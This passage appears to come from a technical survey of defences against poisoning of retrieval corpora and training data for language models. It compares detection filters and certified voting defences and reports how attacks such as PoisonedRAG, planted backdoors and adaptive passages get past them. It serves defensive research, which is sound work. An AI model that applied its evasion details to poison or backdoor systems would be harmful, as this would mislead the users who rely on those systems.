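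An operator can set a threshold from honest passages alone by accepting a chosen rate of false alarms. When Kumar and Sahaym tried this on passages padded with ordinary prose, the miss rate fell only from 98.3% to 75.0%. RAGuard had a worse problem on NQ, because deleting the question had also damaged the ranking. Even with a threshold that rejected 5% of honest passages, it would have missed 79.6% of the false ones.

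These results come from a fairly small study. Kumar and Sahaym used four corpora of 21,000 to 34,000 passages, one retriever and 40 test questions per corpus. For the corpora other than NQ, they generated the false passages themselves from published templates. They also re-implemented seven published filters, including RAGuard, which can introduce errors. In an earlier draft, one filter seemed to reject 98.5% of unpoisoned NQ passages, but the figure fell to 15.4% after they corrected their code.

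Their idea that copied questions and unusual lengths explain good test results works better for whole corpora than for individual filters. For individual filters, it predicted the wrong direction in 40 of 90 cases. They propose no defence of their own, and an attacker who adapted to their detector got 97.7% of false passages past it.

### The 2025 benchmark's defence results

Zhang and colleagues tested seven defences in their benchmark of 13 attacks. Three change how the model answers. InstructRAG prompts the model to explain how the passages support its answer, AstuteRAG merges the passages with the model's knowledge from its training, and RobustRAG has the model answer from each passage separately before combining the results. The table gives attack success on NQ, then the share of questions answered correctly.

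| Defence | PoisonedRAG, black-box | CorruptRAG, rewritten | Optimised blocker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% / 27% | 88% / 4% | 59% / 29% |
| Perplexity | 60% / 27% | 89% / 4% | 63% / 26% |
| InstructRAG | 57% / 39% | 62% / 37% | 0% / 81% |
| AstuteRAG | 58% / 39% | 69% / 23% | 0% / 82% |
| RobustRAG | 31% / 43% | 26% / 46% | 11% / 76% |
| TrustRAG | 5% / 68% | 4% / 70% | 0% / 76% |

Both studies found that perplexity is nearly useless against PoisonedRAG on NQ. Another filter in the benchmark, which rejects passages with unusually long embeddings, did no better. There were few such passages to catch, because the benchmark's system uses cosine similarity, which ignores length. Zhang and colleagues conclude that detection generally fails, but the only pure detectors they tested were these two filters, not RAGuard.

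TrustRAG stopped nearly all the attacks, but often by rejecting all five passages, even when none were poisoned. On the largest expansion of NQ, which adds 30 correct passages for each target question, the template version of CorruptRAG hardly worked, and an unprotected system answered 97% of questions correctly. By rejecting passages, TrustRAG lowered this to 72%, a larger drop than the attack caused.

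This comparison is unfair to TrustRAG in one respect. GPT-4o-mini wrote the extra clean passages, and Zhang and colleagues began each with the target question, so these passages looked much like PoisonedRAG's false ones. TrustRAG's false-positive rate was 3% on the original NQ and 94% on the medium expansion, which has five such passages per question.

Even on the original NQ, other studies found very different rates. Kumar and Sahaym measured 12% with TrustRAG's released code on ten passages per question, and Cheng and colleagues measured 55%.

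The benchmark's averaging may hide some false alarms. In its MS-MARCO test of PoisonedRAG, only about 7 of every 100 retrieved passages were clean. TrustRAG misclassified about 5 of every 100 passages, and only about one of those was a poisoned passage it missed. It must therefore have rejected about four clean passages, roughly half of them. The benchmark reports a false-positive rate of only 10%, probably because it averaged over questions and counted those with no clean passages as zero.

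### Tracing a false answer to its source

When somebody doubts an answer, RAGForensics uses a language model to look for the passages that led to it, which the operator can then delete. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, re-implemented RAGForensics with three models and found that it detected 85% to 99% of PoisonedRAG attacks and took 5 to 17 seconds per question.

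RAGOrigin also tries to identify the passages responsible for a false answer, and its developers tested it on 15 attacks. Kumar and Sahaym examined 500 false passages from that test and found the target question in all of them, but in none of 9,500 legitimate ones. Good accuracy in such a test might not carry over to false passages that omit the question. The tests of RAGForensics had the same weakness.

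TRACE, the method that Chen and colleagues published in June 2026, runs before the system answers and doesn't need to know the false answer. It does need the generator's weights. For each token embedding $x_i$ in a passage, it measures

$$\mathrm{Influence}(x_i) = \big\lVert \nabla_{x_i} \log P_\theta(y \mid x_{1:n}) \big\rVert_2$$

where $y$ is the phrase "Yes, the answer is:". A large value means that a small change to the token would strongly affect the probability of this phrase. TRACE takes the five most influential tokens in each passage, ignoring punctuation, common words and words from the question, and joins neighbouring ones into phrases. If a phrase recurs in enough passages, TRACE repeats the calculation with that phrase as $y$. It raises an alarm if the same influential tokens recur again.

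TRACE detected about 88% of attacks and raised false alarms on 13% of ordinary questions at its balanced setting, which requires a phrase to recur in four of the five passages. If attackers targeted one question in 1,000, operators would get about 130 false alarms for every attack. A more sensitive setting detected 95% to 100% of attacks in the comparison with RAGForensics, but Chen and colleagues give no false-positive rates alongside those figures. Even that setting requires a phrase to recur in three passages, so a single planted passage should escape it.

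An alarm applies to the whole set of retrieved passages and doesn't identify the false ones. However, it comes with a suspected answer, which included part of the attacker's answer about 90% of the time on NQ and MS-MARCO and more than 70% on HotpotQA. An operator could search the corpus for the suspected answer or give it to RAGForensics.

Deleting every passage that contains the suspected answer would be risky, because that answer may be correct. Chen and colleagues collected 17 sets of retrieved passages in which at least three honest passages supported the right answer, and ran TRACE on them with three models. It raised a false alarm in 20 of the 51 tests, and in 16 of those it flagged the correct answer. An operator should therefore check the answer against a source outside the corpus before deleting anything.

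## Proofs that a few poisoned items cannot change an answer

How well the filters worked depended on how researchers had written the false passages, and an attacker can write different ones. A certificate, by contrast, is a proof that no attack within a stated budget can change a given output, even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. The budget is usually a number of items, such as training examples or retrieved passages.

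A certified answer can still be wrong, because the proof shows only that the attacker can't change it. Studies therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test questions whose answers are both correct and certified. A certificate doesn't show whether any poison is present. It also guarantees nothing if the attacker inserts even one more item than the proof assumes, so the operator has to judge how many items an attacker could realistically get in.

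Most certified defences limit how much any one item can influence, then combine the parts by a rule that a minority can't overturn.

### A vote among models trained on separate data

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) applied this idea to training data. The method uses a hash function, a fixed calculation that turns an example into a number, to assign each training example to one of $k$ subsets, and trains a separate model on each subset. All $k$ models classify each new input, and the method returns the label with the most votes. Because the hash depends only on the example itself, a planted example can't move other examples into different subsets, so it affects only one model.

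Suppose 70 of 100 models vote for label A and 30 for label B. The proof assumes the worst, that one poisoned example gives the attacker full control of a model's vote. Each poisoned example can then move one vote from A to B, which narrows the lead by two. After 19 poisoned examples A still leads by 51 to 49, and after 20 the vote is tied. Levine and Feizi break ties in favour of the label with the lower number. The result therefore survives 20 poisoned examples if A has the lower number and 19 if B does. In general, the budget is

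$$\rho = \left\lfloor \frac{n_A - n_B - t}{2} \right\rfloor$$

where $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the vote counts, $t$ is 1 if B would win a tie and 0 otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding down. With more than two labels, the smallest $\rho$ over all of A's rivals applies.

Each addition or deletion counts as one change against the budget. An edit counts as two, because the old version leaves one subset and the new version may enter another. A budget of 20 therefore covers 20 planted examples but only 10 edited ones.

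The calculation also works on data that already contains poison. If 15 of the training examples behind the 70–30 vote were planted, deleting them would take 15 changes. The certificate covers that many changes, so a majority of models trained on the clean data would also have chosen A. A user can calculate the certificate from the votes without knowing which examples were planted.

The guarantee also covers backdoors, because the models vote on the input including any trigger it contains. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) adds the condition that the trigger must not cause errors in models trained on clean data.

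Levine and Feizi tested the method on handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10) and German road signs. At the median budget in the table, the vote was correct and certified for half of the test images. The last column is the number of models multiplied by the training time for one.

| Dataset | Models | Images per model | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Median budget | Training time on one GPU |
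|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 | 6.6 hours |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 | 13.5 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 | 1.2 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 | 2.4 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | – | 5.0 hours |
| Road signs | 50 | 784 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 | 2.2 hours |

The budget can't exceed half the number of models, so an operator who wants a larger budget needs more models. But each model then learns from less data. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 models to 250 lowered both the accuracy and the median budget.

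The shortage of data causes most of this loss. Levine and Feizi also considered a weaker attacker, who can change labels but not images. Every model can then learn visual features from all the images, and only the labels have to stay in separate subsets. With 1,000 models, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 44.5% to 89.0%, and the median budget was 392 changed labels.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) obtains stronger certificates by using each example to train several models. But there may be little more to gain from better voting rules. If the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is true, Deep Partition Aggregation is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided its models need as little training data as possible.

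### Voting on generated text

A language model chooses hundreds of tokens, each affecting the next, whereas an image classifier chooses one label. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) have all the models vote on one token, add the winner to the text, and vote on the next one. The budget for the whole text is the smallest budget among its tokens.

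They also calculate how many changes an attacker needs to produce a particular harmful output. Suppose an assistant is choosing an action, and 40 models vote for "transfer", 35 for "send" and 25 for "delete". If each poisoned example can change one model's vote, three are enough to make "send" win. Making "delete" win takes nine, because the attacker has to move seven votes from "transfer" and two from "send". A user who worries only about deletion can therefore tolerate eight poisoned examples, while a user who worries about any change can tolerate only two.

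In their biggest test, Ghitu and Wicker divided 50,000 examples of tool use into 500 subsets and trained a small adapter on each for the same 1-billion-parameter model. In the median test case, an attacker would have to make at least 249 changes to the data to switch the adapters' vote to another tool. The vote was right 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the base model without adapters. Their main comparison has no adapter trained on all 50,000 examples, so it doesn't show how much splitting the data lowers accuracy.

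Running the 500 adapters in sequence took 150 seconds per response instead of 0.3 seconds. Running them all at once on enough hardware would remove the delay but not the extra computation.

Longer answers are much harder to certify. Ghitu and Wicker split human preferences between pairs of answers into 20 subsets and used them to train another 1-billion-parameter model. Plain voting certified an average of only the first 6.1 tokens of an answer against one poisoned example, and half a token against nine. Ruling out a specific harmful answer was easier, with an average of 20.8 tokens certified against one poisoned example and 9.2 against nine.

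Voting can help even where the proof doesn't apply. When the researchers poisoned 10% of the preference data, far more than the certificates covered, one attack succeeded 48.9% of the time against a single model and 5.7% of the time against models that voted together.

### Clipping and noise in a shared model

Federated learning produces one shared model, so there are no separate models to vote. The server can still limit an update's effect on that model by clipping and adding noise. Earlier defences did this without a proof, but *CRFL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021) combines the two in a way that makes a proof possible.

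After each round, the CRFL server averages the updates, shrinks the shared model if its weights exceed a set length, and adds random noise to every weight. (Norm clipping instead limits each participant's update.) After training, the server makes 1,000 noisy copies of the model, which vote on every input. If an attack has moved the weights only slightly, the noisy copies of the poisoned and clean models are so similar that any answer that wins clearly must be the same for both.

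The guarantee is a distance. The prediction stays the same as long as the attackers have altered their training examples by less than a radius $r$. For $R$ equally strong attackers, the formula simplifies to

$$r = \frac{\sigma}{R\,L\,s}\sqrt{\frac{m}{2C}}, \qquad m = -\log\!\Big(1-\big(\sqrt{p_A}-\sqrt{p_B}\big)^2\Big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the amount of noise, and $L$ measures how strongly a change in an example can affect the gradient. The attacker's strength $s$ combines the weight of the update in the average, its scaling, the poison rate and the amount of local training. The vote shares of the winner and runner-up are $p_A$ and $p_B$, with an allowance for sampling error. $C$ shrinks with every clean round after the attack.

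Vote shares of 70% and 10% give $m = 0.32$, while 90% and 5% give $m = 0.75$ and a radius about 1.5 times as large. An attacker who scales an update by 100 reduces the radius to a hundredth of its size.

More noise also enlarges the radius, but *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (2023) found that it clearly lowered accuracy.

The proof assumes a convex loss, which is bowl-shaped with no separate valleys. The loss of a large language model isn't convex, and Xie and colleagues tested only logistic regression, a much simpler method, on digits, letters and loan records. They also assumed that all the attackers act in one round and train on altered examples, so the proof doesn't cover a participant who submits arbitrary weights. The distance between altered and original examples also makes more sense for pixels than for words.

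Xie and colleagues mention an alternative by Cao and colleagues that is closer to Deep Partition Aggregation. It trains hundreds of federated models and certifies that up to a certain number of malicious participants cannot change the answer, whatever they submit.

### Answering from each passage separately

When a generator reads ten passages together, one false passage can affect everything it writes. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, which has the model answer from each passage separately or abstain. The system then combines the answers by keywords or by token probabilities.

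Suppose a user asks how long a product's warranty lasts, and the model retrieves ten passages and answers from each one separately. Six answers contain "two years", and another, also from an unpoisoned passage, mentions "one year" for the battery. Two passages are irrelevant, so for those the model says it doesn't know. The tenth passage is false and leads to the answer "five years".

The keyword method counts each phrase once per answer, so repetition within a passage doesn't help the attacker. It keeps phrases that appear in at least

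$$\mu = \min(0.2\,n,\ 3)$$

answers, where $n$ is the number of answers other than "I don't know". The two constants are the researchers' settings for short questions. With eight such answers, $\mu$ is 1.6. "Two years" stays with a count of six, while "one year" and "five years" drop out with a count of one. The model then writes its final answer from the remaining phrases and never sees the passages again.

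An attacker who knew this could do better by writing "one year" in the false passage. That phrase would then have a count of two and stay on the list. But no single passage can get "five years" onto the list, because no honest passage contains it. The list can therefore only be "two years" alone or "two years" with "one year". The certification software runs the model on every possible list and certifies the answer if the model is right each time.

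The protection disappears when few passages lead to an answer. With only five, $\mu$ falls to 1, and a phrase from a single false passage gets through.

The second method chooses one token at a time, adding up the probabilities that the model gives each possible next token after reading each passage. Suppose the honest passages give "two" a total of 5.4 and "one" a total of 0.8. A false passage can add at most 1 to any total, because no probability exceeds 1, so "two" still wins. For longer texts, if the lead is small, the system uses the token that the model would choose without retrieval.

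The table shows Llama 2 7B's accuracy on 100 questions per dataset, with ten retrieved passages. RealtimeQA contains questions about the news. The last column shows certified accuracy against one planted passage.

| Dataset and method | Ordinary RAG, no attack | RobustRAG, no attack | RobustRAG, certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, multiple choice | 79% | 78% | 69% |
| RealtimeQA, keywords | 61% | 64% | 34% |
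| RealtimeQA, token probabilities | 61% | 61% | 31% |
| NQ, keywords | 57% | 56% | 31% |
| NQ, token probabilities | 57% | 53% | 36% |

RobustRAG lowered ordinary accuracy only slightly on these questions, but the certificates covered only about half of the correct free-text answers. Certification worked much better on multiple-choice questions because the attacker can't introduce a new answer and the system can count votes. Quality fell more on biographies, where the keyword method lowered the score from 71.8 to 62.2 out of 100. In the researchers' speed tests with another model, RobustRAG took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as ordinary RAG.

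Certified accuracy is a lower limit on accuracy under attack, and the attacks that the researchers tried did less damage than that limit allows. A prompt injection in one passage left ordinary RAG with 1% accuracy on RealtimeQA, while the keyword method still scored 64%. Part of the gap between certified and measured accuracy may come from the proof, because the software stops when there are too many possible keyword lists to check.

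Computing this certificate requires the original, unpoisoned passages and the correct answer, so it can only measure how well the system would hold up on a test set. Unlike the vote among models, it isn't available to someone asking a new question.

### A graph of contradictions

Keywords leave out much of what a passage contains. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) uses the separate answers only to choose passages, then gives those passages to the generator in full.

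A second model checks every pair of answers for a contradiction. The system builds a graph with one point per passage and a line between any two passages whose answers contradict each other. It then looks for the largest set of points with no lines between them, called a maximum independent set. If passages 1, 2 and 4 lead to the answer that a warranty lasts two years, and passages 3 and 5 lead to five years, it keeps 1, 2 and 4. When two sets are equally large, it chooses the one with the higher-ranked passages. For example, if passages 1 and 4 lead to one answer and passages 2 and 3 lead to another, it keeps 1 and 4.

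If the contradiction checks are perfect and more than half the passages are honest, the largest set without contradictions consists of all the honest passages. Honest passages agree with one another, so together they form such a set. Any other such set that contains a false passage can't contain any honest ones, so it must be smaller.

Shen and colleagues prove a weaker result for checks that are sometimes wrong, as real ones are. If at most a fifth of the passages are false and the checks' error rates are low enough, the probability of selecting a false passage falls exponentially as the number of passages grows.

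The condition on error rates is hard to meet. With eight honest passages, the model must wrongly report a contradiction for fewer than one in 16 honest pairs. With 16 honest passages the limit is one in 32, so it becomes stricter as the theorem becomes more useful. The proof also assumes that errors are independent, although a cleverly worded passage might cause an error in every comparison. When Kumar and Sahaym tested a filter of this kind on their four corpora, it rejected 42% of legitimate passages.

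Shen and colleagues report measured accuracy rather than certified accuracy. The table gives results for GPT-4o-mini with ten passages, one containing a prompt injection. The biography scores are out of 100.

| System | Task | No attack | Attack in first passage | Attack in tenth passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | NQ | 66.6% | 31.2% | 41.0% |
| RobustRAG, keywords | NQ | 60.4% | 57.6% | 59.4% |
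| ReliabilityRAG | NQ | 66.0% | 59.6% | 65.4% |
| Ordinary RAG | Biographies | 81.0 | 65.6 | 9.8 |
| RobustRAG, keywords | Biographies | 61.2 | 60.4 | 61.4 |
| ReliabilityRAG | Biographies | 80.1 | 77.9 | 79.0 |

ReliabilityRAG kept nearly all of the ordinary quality, and it did best when the false passage ranked last. Shen and colleagues argue that this is more likely in web search, because search companies have spent decades making their engines resistant to manipulation. Xiang and colleagues assume an attacker can control ranking. That seems more realistic for a company's document store, since the false passages in PoisonedRAG usually took most of the top places.

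Two methods also offer guarantees for retrieval. *PRA-RAG* (2026) proves an upper limit on how far false passages can shift the combined meaning of the retrieved text. This is weaker than a proof that the answer stays the same, since a small shift in meaning could still change a date in the answer. *RAGSentinel* (2026) looks for a certifiable consensus among passages and passes only trusted ones to the generator.

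### When honest passages are few or disagree

Both retrieval guarantees hold only if genuine passages that answer the question outnumber the false ones. Shen and colleagues found that only 31% of the documents Google returned for NQ questions contained the correct answer, and only 26% for RealtimeQA. At these rates, about three of every ten retrieved passages would contain the correct answer, and three false passages would equal them in number.

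For large sets of results, ReliabilityRAG draws 20 samples of two documents each, favouring high ranks, and compares the answers from these samples. A false document at the top of 50 results has about 10% of the sampling weight. By the paper's theorem, most of the samples should then be free of it at least 97.9% of the time. But in tests on RealtimeQA, a false document in first place still reached the final selection for 61.4% of questions, probably because many of the samples without it contained no answer and so couldn't outvote those that included it.

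Some questions can only be answered by combining passages. If one passage names a film's composer and another gives the composer's birthplace, a model that reads them separately will output "I don't know" when asked where the film's composer was born. RobustRAG can put several passages in each group, but one false passage then compromises its whole group, and there are fewer groups to outvote it. Xiang and colleagues tested only questions that one passage can answer, and suggest splitting harder questions into simpler steps.

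Honest sources may also disagree. If nine old pages name a company's former chief executive and one new page names the current one, a majority rule returns the outdated answer. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a consistent majority, which may not exist for a disputed question.

They also describe a passage that leads the model to a harmless answer when it reads the passage alone and a harmful one when it reads it with other passages. Such a passage could pass the contradiction check and then take effect in the final prompt. RobustRAG's keyword method avoids this attack because its final prompt contains no passages.

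### Certified budgets and known attacks

In one pretraining experiment, about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor. To withstand that many, the winning answer in a vote must lead by about 500 votes, which requires at least 500 models even if they all agree. The largest model in the experiment was trained on 260 billion tokens. Dividing these among 500 models would leave 520 million tokens each, enough for a model with only 26 million parameters at 20 tokens per parameter.

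A developer could instead train 500 full-size models on the smaller subsets. The total training computation would be about the same, but each model would be trained on far too little text to be useful, and all 500 would have to run for every token of an answer.

A larger corpus doesn't solve the problem. If each model needs 260 billion tokens, a corpus of 11 trillion tokens is enough to train 42 models, and the guarantee covers at most 21 poisoned documents.

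Fine-tuning is more promising because each model starts with general abilities and may need only a few examples. In the tool-use experiment, 100 examples per model were enough to improve accuracy. At that rate, the certified budget can reach one poisoned example for every 200 in the dataset. The budget therefore grows with the dataset, while the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs stays nearly constant. The table compares the largest budgets possible at this rate with the sizes of earlier attacks.

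| Fine-tuning dataset | Largest possible budget | Poisoned examples in a known attack |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 tool-use examples | 250 | 50–90 planted a backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo |
| 4,000 customer-service traces | 20 | 200 made an agent leak data |
| 546 examples for a prompt filter | 2 | 25 let every tested injection through |

The attack in the first row used different data and a different payload, so the comparison is only rough. The certificate also doesn't cover the base model, which all 500 adapters in the tool-use experiment shared. A backdoor planted during that model's pretraining could affect every vote.

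The main results for retrieval cover cases where one of ten retrieved passages is false. That would include attacks designed to work with a single passage, but PoisonedRAG plants five passages for each question. RobustRAG's certified accuracy was zero when five of the ten passages were false.
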